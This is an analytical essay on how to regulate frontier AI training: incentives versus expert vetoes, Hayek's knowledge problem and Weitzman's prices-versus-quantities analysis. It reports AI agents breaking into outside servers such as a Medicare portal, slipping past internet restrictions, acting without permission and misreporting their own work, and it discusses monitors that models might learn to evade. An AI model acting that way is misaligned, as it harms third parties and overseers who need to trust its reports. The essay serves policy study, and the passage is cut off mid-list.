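# Regulating frontier AI training: incentives for developers or direct control by experts

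## Which training decisions would be regulated, and by what means?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Very few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten and the cost of their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Regulating the training of frontier models means regulating choices a developer makes while building them, such as when to start a run, what behaviour to reward, which tools to allow and when to stop.

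American federal law leaves these training decisions to the companies for now. In *United States*, a survey from late November 2026, the lawyer Tam lists voluntary federal measures, several bills that Congress has not passed, and a few state laws. Pressure for more regulation grew over the summer of 2026, when developers disclosed one after another that models under test had broken into outside organisations' computers.

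### How a frontier model is made

Companies publish little about who inside them knows what, so the right-hand column below is partly an inference from the nature of the work.

| Stage | Typical decisions | Who knows most about them |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | When to start; which data to include; how much computation to commit | Pretraining researchers and infrastructure engineers |
| Reinforcement learning | Which tasks to set; what to reward; whether the model may use the internet | The managers of the run and the engineers who write its tasks and scoring |
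| Testing | Which dangers to look for; what result should stop the model going further; how tightly to seal the test | Evaluation and security teams |
| Internal deployment | Which staff get access; what the model may touch; whether it may help to build its successor | Safety staff who monitor the model and employees who use it |
| Release | Whether to ship; to whom; behind which safeguards | Safety and product leads, senior management |

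In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a body of text that comes close to the whole internet. This produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, which is how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ruled out a security incident as the cause. Although the delay was public, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether six weeks was too long or too short.

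In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some decisions at this stage are fine-grained. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI guidelines from September 2026 that recommend cleaning the training tasks of exploitable flaws, tuning graders to penalise cheating, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the graders so that the model does not learn to evade the people and programs that monitor that reasoning. Other decisions are among the largest in the industry. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was holding back its largest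 planned run altogether.

Testing continues throughout development and matters most before a model gains wider access. Isolating tests from outside systems has seemed more important since Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this finding alongside disclosures by Google and Meta.

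Internal deployment, a developer's own use of its model, often begins long before the public hears of it. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider internal use. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days between finishing a model's training and using it in research on future models; Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days, as InfoCom reports.

Release is the decision that outsiders see. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, so a model rejected at the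 release stage can return to the reinforcement learning stage. A rule that applied only to release would not cover most of this process.

### External harm

The usual reason for regulating training decisions is that they can harm people outside the firm and its customers, and market prices don't reflect that harm. Economists call this a negative externality, and factory smoke is the textbook case. A clear example from AI is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models got into its servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated the models during its test.

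Suppose a risky training choice is worth *B* to the developer, with an expected loss of *C* to the developer and *H* to everyone else. The developer gains by going ahead whenever *B* is greater than *C*, but the choice is worthwhile overall only if *B* is greater than *C* + *H*. If, hypothetically, *B* is $20 million, *C* is $5 million and *H* is $30 million, even a careful and well-informed developer can expect to gain $15 million from a choice that leaves the world as a whole $15 million worse off.

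In practice, *C* is far from zero, so companies do bear some of the harm they cause. In its August post, OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. Training also has external benefits, for instance when others build on a published safety technique, and a full account would have to set these against *H*. The case for regulation rests mostly on expected rather than recorded harm. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents disclosed so far had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion.

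### One decision under two kinds of rule

One training decision that could be regulated is whether to start a reinforcement-learning run in which the model can use the internet. Developers have reason to want this, because customers will use the finished model on live websites, and practice on prepared copies prepares it less well. The danger is that a model learning by trial and error will try things on other people's computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) calls training without live internet access the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. That judgement does not bind other developers. It is also harder to carry out than it sounds. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

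An incentive-based rule leaves this decision with the developer and attaches a cost or reward to its results. The cost might be liability for damage, a tax or a compulsory insurance premium, and the reward might be a legal benefit for developers who take certain precautions. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, centered on a rule of this type. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, developers would have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if a breach of that duty caused such a harm. Under this type of rule, the developer decides whether to go ahead with the internet run and bears the consequences. No official has to understand the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model runs)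 before the run begins, though a court may have to afterwards if something goes wrong.

Direct control means that a public authority, or experts acting for it, can approve, delay, change or forbid the decision. For the internet run, the developer would submit its safety argument to an outside expert, who would examine it, perhaps test the sandbox by attacking it, and then approve or refuse the run. A developer that started without approval would break the law even if no harm followed. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 includes a similar power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

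Liability leaves the developer, who is best placed to estimate *B* and *C*, to do so. Outsiders only have to measure the harm that occurred and trace it to its cause. This reduces what they need to know, provided that the developer can foresee the harm and pay for it. An expert with a veto has to judge *B*, *C* and *H* together, in advance, for a system that other people built. Wrong decisions under liability also show up as damage, whereas a wrong refusal leaves no visible evidence because nobody sees the model that the run would have produced.

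A legislature can use incentives and direct control at once. Amodei would keep ordinary liability in place even for companies that meet every new requirement. OpenAI already recommends a private version of the veto. Its September guidelines say that several senior figures, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case for a frontier run (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe), and that each should be able to stop it, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The industry is therefore already familiar with the idea that a run needs somebody's permission, and the dispute is about who should give it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), an analyst who is wary of new regulation, finds it practical, at least in principle, to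 require evaluations before a model helps to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had met them.

### The range between them

Most existing and proposed rules lie somewhere between pure liability and a veto, and the internet run helps to place them.

Of the possible rules, disclosure relies most on incentives. A developer would have to tell the public or an agency that it trains with live internet access and what precautions it takes, but it could still go ahead. Any pressure to change its plans would come from customers, investors, journalists and courts acting on the information. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these two laws with one in Illinois as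 statutes based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A safety framework already goes beyond disclosure. Scholars use the term management-based regulation for laws that require a company to write its own safety plan and follow it. The company chooses the measures, and breaking its own plan becomes an offence. Such a plan might promise that no training run gets internet access without a review, or it might not address the subject at all. OpenAI's framework for complying with California and EU law applies its risk processes to models deployed externally and, for certain risks, internally. A training run that precedes any deployment seems to fall outside that wording, which is a problem if the danger arises during the run itself.

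Audits go further because someone other than the developer checks whether it kept to the plan. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could report that the internet run broke the company's rules, though usually after the run had ended. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft federal bill combines regular outside reviews with a narrow stopping power. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of killing or gravely injuring over 50 people or causing losses above $1 billion. It is not obvious whether a training run counts as "use". The next steps up are fixed waiting periods and then licences to train, which are full direct control.

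The order is rough, because a vague disclosure duty backed by heavy fines may constrain a developer more than an audit by a friendly firm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out many of these options. They ranged from voluntary certification through compulsory disclosure, audits and fines to licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. The paper compared licences for development to the special certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft. It is now dated. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences might be excessive for the models of 2023, the most advanced of which cost tens of millions of dollars, and they described risk assessment before training as a nascent practice. The paper remains useful as a survey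 of the options and for its warning that a regulator without enough expertise is liable to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it oversees.

### What a regulator may not know

The standard objection to the more controlling options in this range is that the regulator doesn't know enough. This objection conflates three different gaps in knowledge that have different remedies.

The firm already has some of the relevant facts and could give them to the regulator. In 2023 Toner and Fist, reporting on workshops with academics, industry and civil society, listed what a register of frontier models might collect: the computation used, key information about data and architecture, test results, and risk and security practices. For the internet run, the register would also include the sandbox's design and a log of every earlier escape. A clear legal duty to report can reduce the gap between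 what the firm and the regulator know, which economists call information asymmetry. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes two cases from 2026 in which the duty was unclear. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the Act requires developers to report.

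Tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully write down, is harder to transfer. The economist Friedrich Hayek built part of his case against central planning on a similar kind of knowledge. Responding to alarms in OpenAI's monitoring procedure takes tacit knowledge. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A regulator could receive every transcript behind such an alarm and still lack the experience to tell a clumsy agent from a dangerous one. More paperwork will not supply that experience, but hiring people who have done the work might, as might placing outside evaluators inside the company. Written safety cases can turn some know-how into text, but OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety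 cases for frontier AI training* that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own emergent complexity.

That concession concerns facts that nobody has yet. Anderljung and colleagues noted that particular abilities can appear quite suddenly as models grow and that nobody can test exhaustively for everything a general-purpose model might do. Two years later, Ball and Ramakrishnan still found the nature of the dangerous properties unclear and contested. In July 2026 OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Engineers then replayed some of those episodes to check a new monitoring system. No disclosure law could have revealed the problem beforehand, because OpenAI did not know about it either. Similarly, nobody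 knows what the model in the internet run will attempt after two more weeks of training, because that version does not exist yet.

Some questions about training can be answered only by experiments, which take time. OpenAI held back its largest run while it trained smaller ones to see how they behaved. On such questions, the developer has a much weaker claim to know best, but outside experts have no better answer. The two can still disagree about how long to wait for the evidence, and the developer bears the expense of waiting while other people bear much of the risk of going ahead.

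## Does Hayek's knowledge problem apply to AI training?

Hayek's argument about knowledge grew out of a dispute over socialism. Around 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that no society with an elaborate division of labour could do without market prices, and defenders of planning, among them Oskar Lange, tried to answer him. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked where a planning board would get the figures it needed for its calculations. Opponents of AI regulation now put much the same question to officials who want a say in how companies train models. The question is a stronger objection to some kinds of rule than to others, and developers have to answer it too.

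### Hayek's argument step by step

Hayek first supposes that a planner knows every resource, every technique and everybody's preferences. Only a problem of logic would then remain, and economists know how to solve it. The planner should allocate goods so that the rate at which one can replace another at the margin is the same in all their uses. Suppose one more tonne of steel is worth two tonnes of aluminium to a car plant and three to a shipyard. The planner should then send steel to the shipyard and aluminium to the car plant until the two rates match. Hayek accepts the mathematics but objects that nobody ever has all the figures it requires.

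Hayek's first premise is that much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Hayek contrasts this with scientific knowledge, which is knowledge of general rules. He concedes that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available, although somebody still has to choose them. This concession matters for AI because part of what developers know about training is scientific.

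Second, circumstances keep changing. Managers have to adjust every day, for instance when a supplier fails to deliver. Planning a whole economy would be much easier if a plan could stay in place for years.

The third premise is that this knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other respects, and the right decision may depend on one of those differences. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

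That person, however, knows little about the rest of the economy and relies on prices to adjust to changes elsewhere. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either event raises its price. Tens of thousands of users then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which become more expensive in turn. Hardly any of these people need to know why the price of tin rose.

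Hayek needs both parts of this argument. The first three premises show that a central authority knows too little to decide well. He relies on prices to explain how decisions made separately by many people will fit together, which those premises don't show.

### Tacit knowledge and computing power

The term tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in the remark that we know more than we can tell. His point differs from Hayek's. The shipper could describe the half-empty steamer over the telephone, but there are too many such facts and each is soon out of date. Faster reporting would help with that problem, but not with tacit knowledge such as how to ride a bicycle, because a cyclist can't enable the planning board's members to ride by describing it to them.

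People who train models probably have both kinds of knowledge. An engineer may know that one grader has been giving odd scores since Tuesday and be able to report it in a message. She may also have a feel, which she couldn't put into words, for when a model is improving suspiciously fast.

Whether better computers would make central planning work depends on what Hayek thought planners lacked. If the obstacle was the amount of information, a powerful enough AI system might remove it. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised this possibility in Project Syndicate's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), where he wrote that AI may have changed the game even if Hayek was right about decentralisation. A set of working notes, *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, argues the opposite. According to the notes, a shopkeeper's hunch about what to stock comes from running the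 shop with something at stake, so no computer could collect it beforehand, and people who know that a planner is optimising over them will game the planner. The notes also list the objections that AI systems already beat individuals at predicting demand and managing stock, and that "tacit" knowledge may just be knowledge nobody has yet turned into data.

The 1945 essay mostly supports the simpler reading. Hayek writes about scattered knowledge that already exists, and he allows that a single mind possessing all of it could conceivably reach the market's solution. In later work, he more fully developed the idea that competition is a way to discover new facts.

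For training, though, the stronger reading fits better, except that facts about a model that does not exist yet come only from training it, which has little to do with buying and selling. A public laboratory that did the same training run would learn the same things. So this part of the argument favours whoever does the training and has little bearing on whether that should be a private company.

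### Hayekian arguments against AI regulation

Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, makes the most sweeping version of the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, he argues that government cannot regulate AI effectively. He writes that neither federal nor state regulators know enough to determine what AI should become, and that politics would in any case turn limited oversight into expansive control. His employer describes the article more mildly in *CFJ Op-Ed*, saying that Depp does not want a regulatory vacuum and asks policymakers to be humble about what they can know in advance.

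Deciding what AI should become would be a central planner's task, and Hayek's premises give strong reasons against attempting it. Few proposals about training would require this. An expert who decides whether a model may use the live internet during a training run needs to know a lot, but does not need to predict which products people will want in 2030.

Other work from the same centre shows that taking the knowledge problem seriously is compatible with positions ranging from no regulation to national technical standards. In comments on AI rules, the International Center for Law & Economics accepts regulation that corrects a demonstrated market failure, provided that the tool fits the failure and the benefits exceed the costs. Its director of innovation policy, Kristian Stout, went further in the centre's *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness*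 (2025), where he praised an order that, as he read it, gave the federal government a clear role in setting standards for foundational models.

Several writers also claim that market forces, rather than regulators, would restrain developers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators* argues that regulation weakens these forces, which would normally deal with problems nobody anticipated. According to The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, users send billions of queries and corrections and abandon products they distrust, so companies must fix faults or lose business. The article argues that this process draws on far more data than an oversight board could obtain.

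Howell (2024) makes a more careful argument in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, written before the current generation of models. She argues that regulated firms know more than their regulators, but that people inside AI companies are also still learning what their systems can do. She uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which can be measured, and uncertainty, which cannot. In her view, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 order on AI were both based on the assumption that developers clearly understood the risks, and so required extensive paperwork about outcomes that remained uncertain. Howell wants regulators who understand the industry well enough to exercise judgement, and does not conclude that regulation must fail. But she notes that a federal agency had already found skilled people scarce because developers want to hire them too, which is a practical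 form of Hayek's difficulty about choosing the experts.

In his Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu observes that Hayek's critique has underpinned objections to all kinds of regulation for decades, but he says Hayek may have been right about a narrower claim, that economic decentralisation is desirable. One can accept that claim and still support regulation. A building code, for example, lets builders decide what to build but forbids some ways of wiring a house. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), a Hayekian critique, attacks Acemoglu's own essay *Harms of AI* for advocating broad state regulation.

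The knowledge problem can also be an argument for keeping safeguards. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026), a personal essay, applies it to the US Department of Defense, which early in 2026 demanded that Anthropic drop its own restrictions and allow military use of its model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. The essay argues on Hayekian grounds that the officials were wrong to demand less caution, because they were overriding people who knew better where the system fails. If that is right, it is equally a reason for regulators to hesitate before requiring more caution than engineers think necessary.

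### The missing price

A manager planning a training run gets information through prices, as Hayek described. The prices of chips, electricity and researchers' time reflect how other people would use these resources, and an official would be unlikely to set those prices better. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* uses AI's global production chain, with its many interdependent parts, to argue that free markets and competition reduce risk better than central regulation. The chain is a good example of coordination through prices, but it doesn't support the conclusion about risk, because none of the prices that link miners, chipmakers and data centres reflects the danger to a stranger's server.

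Suppose that hospitals around the world move their records onto poorly protected machines. A training run with live internet access is now more dangerous, just as tin becomes scarcer when a mine closes. But nothing the manager pays for has gone up in price, so she has no new reason to economise on internet access, and she never learns what the hospitals know about their own exposure. Leaving the decision to the person on the spot works for tin because the price reflects everybody else's situation, but it doesn't work for external harm, which the prices she pays don't reflect.

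External harm has no market price, so Hayek's argument gives no reason to expect the market to handle it better than a regulator, but this does not show that a regulator would do well. Facts about possible harm are as scattered as the facts Hayek described. Each hospital knows something about its own weaknesses and how much harm a day without its systems would do, and a regulator would also have to estimate the total without a price. Liability and taxes are meant to supply the missing price, but it is still difficult to set at the right level.

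Defenders of the market would answer that reputation serves the same function as a price. The Daily Economy holds that every user implicitly votes on a company, which must respond or fail. This is plausible for harm to customers, who notice it and can leave. Bystanders are not customers and cannot leave, so reputation protects them only if someone discovers the harm and customers then hear about it and care.

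### Planning inside the developer

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using the market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts, so it is often cheaper for a manager to direct employees than to rely on prices. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market.

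Frontier developers are planned organisations in Coase's sense. Executives decide how much computation each team gets and which runs go ahead. They presumably work from summaries, which leave out much of what the engineers know, for the reason Hayek gave about statistics. Executives therefore have the same kind of knowledge problem as a regulator, but a smaller one, because they can question an engineer the same afternoon, they chose her for the job, and they have often done similar work.

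Hayek would not have found this embarrassing, because he thought that everybody plans and that the dispute was over whether one authority or many competing people should do it. In his view, delegating planning to organised industries amounted to monopoly. It is doubtful that a handful of developers provides the competition he had in mind.

A break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how little a developer may know about what its models are doing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Somebody had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards usual in public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time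 on 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company apparently did not notice its own agent's error for weeks, and the public heard of it only in late September. This counts against The Daily Economy's claim that AI's errors "become visible instantly".

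It is also hard to say who Hayek's "man on the spot" was in this case. Apparently nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough to step in, and the relevant knowledge was somewhere in a huge volume of records. The company found it by searching those records centrally, which is close to what Hayek thought could not work for an economy, although finding misconduct in logs is far easier than allocating steel. OpenAI has since added monitoring. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that staff can now halt a training run when the model goes online in ways the company has not permitted. How much a developer knows about its own runs therefore depends partly on how closely it monitors them.

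The Australian government did no better, since its own systems missed the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI finally emailed the agency on 10 September, but it used an address for public tip-offs, and the agency's security team did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Albanese's office heard nine days after the email. A regulator who relied on channels like these could not have helped during the run.

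OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it wrote to the agency, so missing knowledge explains only part of the delay. The company may have spent some of that time checking the facts, but it has apologised for responding slowly, and the obvious remedy is a duty to report. Australia now plans one as part of new standards for frontier developers, which a new regulator would enforce with financial penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The parliamentary inquiry also wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. That proposal fits Hayek's third premise better than most, because it puts outsiders where the knowledge is. But it would not have helped on 19 June if, as seems likely, nobody inside the company had the knowledge either.

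### What a regulator must know to forbid something

The best reply to the Hayekian case against direct control is that forbidding a single act requires much less knowledge than planning, which involves comparing all the possible uses of a resource. Lawmakers can ban breaking into other people's computers without any opinion about what programmers should do with their time. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* argues that, on Hayek's premises, the state may set general constraints and prohibit especially dangerous uses, but should leave particular technical decisions to those with the local knowledge. Even The Daily Economy accepts regulation where somebody demonstrably uses AI as a weapon of war or modifies it for crime.

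In the notation used earlier, a risky choice is harmful overall if its value to the developer, *B*, is less than the expected losses to the developer and to everyone else, *C* + *H*. A regulator who can establish only that *B* is at most $25 million and *H* at least $30 million knows enough to forbid the choice, even without exact figures. If the regulator knows only that *H* is between $1 million and $100 million, they can't tell whether the choice is harmful overall. So a regulator needs little knowledge to justify a ban when the harm is plainly large compared with the benefit, but a great deal when the two are close or the harm is very uncertain. Many training decisions are of the harder kind, because the harm is a small chance of something very bad.

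Hayekians reply that a regulator who forbids something must still know what everyone gives up as a result. Wrong refusals are hard to see, so officials are blamed only when something goes wrong and, according to The Daily Economy, will probably forbid and delay too much. The developer can at least estimate its own losses, but it has a strong incentive to exaggerate them to a regulator. Economists have built formal models of this problem.

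The size of the loss depends on what the developer can do instead. In a hypothetical internet run, *B* is $20 million, *C* is $5 million and *H* is $30 million, while training on prepared copies of websites would be worth $12 million and endanger nobody. A ban on live access then costs the developer only $3 million ($15 million minus $12 million) and leaves the world $27 million better off. If the expected harm to others were only $1 million, because the developer had sealed the run very well, the same ban would leave the world $2 million worse off. The ban breaks even when the expected harm is $3 million. A regulator may be able to judge whether the harm exceeds that, but the break-even point depends on how good the copies are, which the developer knows best.

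Hayek's objection applies more to some forms of direct control than to others. A ban on live internet access lets the developer use local knowledge to choose the cheapest substitute. An expert who approves runs one at a time, on condition that the developer change the reward or the set of tasks, starts to make the developer's choices. The more conditions the expert attaches, the closer the job comes to planning. This argument implies that direct control should work best for a few clearly described acts and worst for the daily details of reinforcement learning.

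Hayek's premise about change applies to bans as well. A ban on live internet access that makes sense while monitoring is poor may serve no purpose once monitoring is good, and somebody has to notice that the situation has changed. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes that AI regulations expire unless renewed and be reviewed periodically. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, goes further and argues that the law must not chase technology, however fast it moves. General laws probably age better than technical ones, but they can leave gaps. In November, five months after the agent got into the Medicare portal, ABC News reported that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

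## What can a regulator achieve when the firm knows more?

Economists have studied since the 1970s how well a regulator can do when a firm knows its own costs and has reason to exaggerate them. Two lines of this work bear on AI training. One compares putting a price on an activity with setting a limit on it. The other examines what a regulator gains by offering a firm several contracts and learning from the one it picks. Both give exact answers in simple cases, but they assume that somebody can measure what the regulator is trying to control, which is much easier for a power station's smoke than for a training run.

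### A price or a limit

*Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, considers a regulator who wants a firm to supply a good such as clean air. The regulator can order a certain amount, or set a price per unit and let the firm choose the amount. If the regulator has full knowledge, both methods give the same result. Weitzman argued that finding the right price takes the same information as finding the right amount, contrary to the common claim that prices need less. He also pointed out that companies could use internal prices to run their own divisions but almost never do. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning.

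The methods differ when the regulator must commit before it knows the firm's costs. Suppose the regulator plans for 10 units of safety work, such as testing and monitoring. At that level, one more unit should prevent $10 million of harm and cost the developer $10 million, so the plan is right on average. But the developer's true cost per unit is equally likely to be $1 million higher or $1 million lower than expected. Each additional unit costs $1 million more than the one before, because the developer does the easy work first.

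If the regulator orders 10 units of safety work, it gets 10 units, whatever the developer's costs. If it pays $10 million per unit (or charges that much for every unit left undone), the developer supplies 9 units when its costs are high and 11 when they are low. Some adjustment is desirable, since safety work is less worthwhile when it costs more. Whether the developer adjusts too much depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra unit falls.

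If each unit prevents $4 million less harm than the one before, the ideal amounts are 9.8 and 10.2 units, and the fixed order is nearly right. If each unit prevents only $0.25 million less, the ideal amounts are 9.2 and 10.8 units, and the price comes closer than the order.

| Fall in benefit with each extra unit | Ideal amount (high cost / low cost) | Expected loss from ordering 10 units | Expected loss from a $10 million price | Advantage of the price |
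|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 9.8 / 10.2 | $0.1 million | $1.6 million | −$1.5 million |
| $0.25 million | 9.2 / 10.8 | $0.4 million | $0.025 million | +$0.375 million |

The last column follows from Weitzman's formula. The advantage of a price over a fixed amount is *s*(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²), where *s* is the variance of the firm's marginal cost, *c* is the steepness of marginal cost and *b* is the steepness of marginal benefit. (These are unrelated to the earlier *B* and *C*, a developer's gains and losses.) Here *s* and *c* are both 1, and *b* is 4 or 0.25. An order for a minimum of safety work is in effect a limit on risk, and it is better than a price whenever *b* is greater than *c*. More uncertainty about costs makes the difference between the two methods larger but doesn't change which is better.

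Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would get each one flown at the lowest cost, but too few planes might turn up, and then people would die. It is better to order planes to fly and accept some waste.

The rule also seems to hold when several governments regulate at once, as American states and the EU now do with AI. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, showed that each government should still compare its own two slopes if their uncertainties are independent.

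### If harm rises sharply past some capability

Many people who worry about frontier models expect harm to rise suddenly, for instance once a model can break into well-defended systems by itself. A little more restraint would then prevent a great deal of harm near that point but hardly any well short of it. This makes marginal benefit very steep, so *b* is large and the formula favours a limit. This is probably the best theoretical argument for capability limits such as those in Amodei's proposal.

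The argument requires the regulator to know roughly where the danger begins. Suppose a model will cause $100 million of damage once its capability passes some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 on a hypothetical scale. Each extra point of capability in that range then adds $1 million of expected harm. Marginal harm is constant, so *b* is zero and the formula favours a price, even though the actual harm occurs all at once at the threshold. If testing narrowed the range to between 95 and 105, expected harm would be zero up to 95 and then rise by $10 million a point, and a limit just below 95 would look much better. Research on where dangerous capabilities begin therefore helps the regulator decide which kind of rule to use, as well as how strict to make it.

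This calculation treats a small chance of a huge loss like any other expected loss, but a regulator may want to be more cautious when nobody can undo the damage. Weitzman also leaned toward caution, for a different reason. The loss from using a price grows without bound as marginal benefit becomes steeper or marginal cost becomes flatter, whereas a price has a very large advantage only if both are nearly flat. He thought planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities because these are better at avoiding very bad mistakes.

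A further correction probably favours limits on AI training too. The basic formula assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit. But a model that is unusually hard to test may well badly need testing, and under a price the developer would test less in that case. To allow for this, Weitzman subtracts *k*/*c*, where *k* is the covariance between marginal cost and marginal benefit. In the example where a price had an advantage of 0.375, a covariance of 0.5 turns it into a disadvantage of 0.125.

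A price works better when many firms share the work, because firms with low costs do more of it and one firm's excess partly cancels another's shortfall. In the steep example, a limit beat a price by 1.5 for a single firm, but a price is better with more than four firms if their costs are independent. If the correlation between their costs is 0.5, the limit remains better for any number of firms. Frontier developers buy similar chips and use similar methods, so their costs are likely to move together.

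In Weitzman's model, the firm knows its costs when it acts, and nobody learns anything about harm along the way. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a developer that privately learns during its research whether its technology is dangerous. The regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn or how fast, so it picks the rule that does best in the worst case. That rule charges a fixed fee at the start and nothing for each step of research after that, until a hard stop.

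Without a charge per step, nothing distorts the developer's response to news. Since the developer always wants to go further than the regulator, any news bad enough to make it stop would make the regulator want to stop too. The hard stop guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which each month without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to persuade a regulator with the same evidence. Under a simple tax on each unit of research, this can continue with no limit on the regulator's losses. A regulator that learns for itself should move the stopping point as its own beliefs change, which makes its expertise valuable.

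This result fits frontier training unusually well, because a developer learns about an AI model by building it. But planning for the worst case comes close to assuming that a hard stop is needed. The theoretical model also treats research as varying only in amount, and leaves out liability after the event.

### What the formula assumes

Weitzman was open about how much his formula leaves out, and several of his assumptions are doubtful for AI:

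- Uncertainty about costs is small, and marginal cost and marginal benefit are close to straight lines around the planned amount. A cliff in the harm strains this badly.
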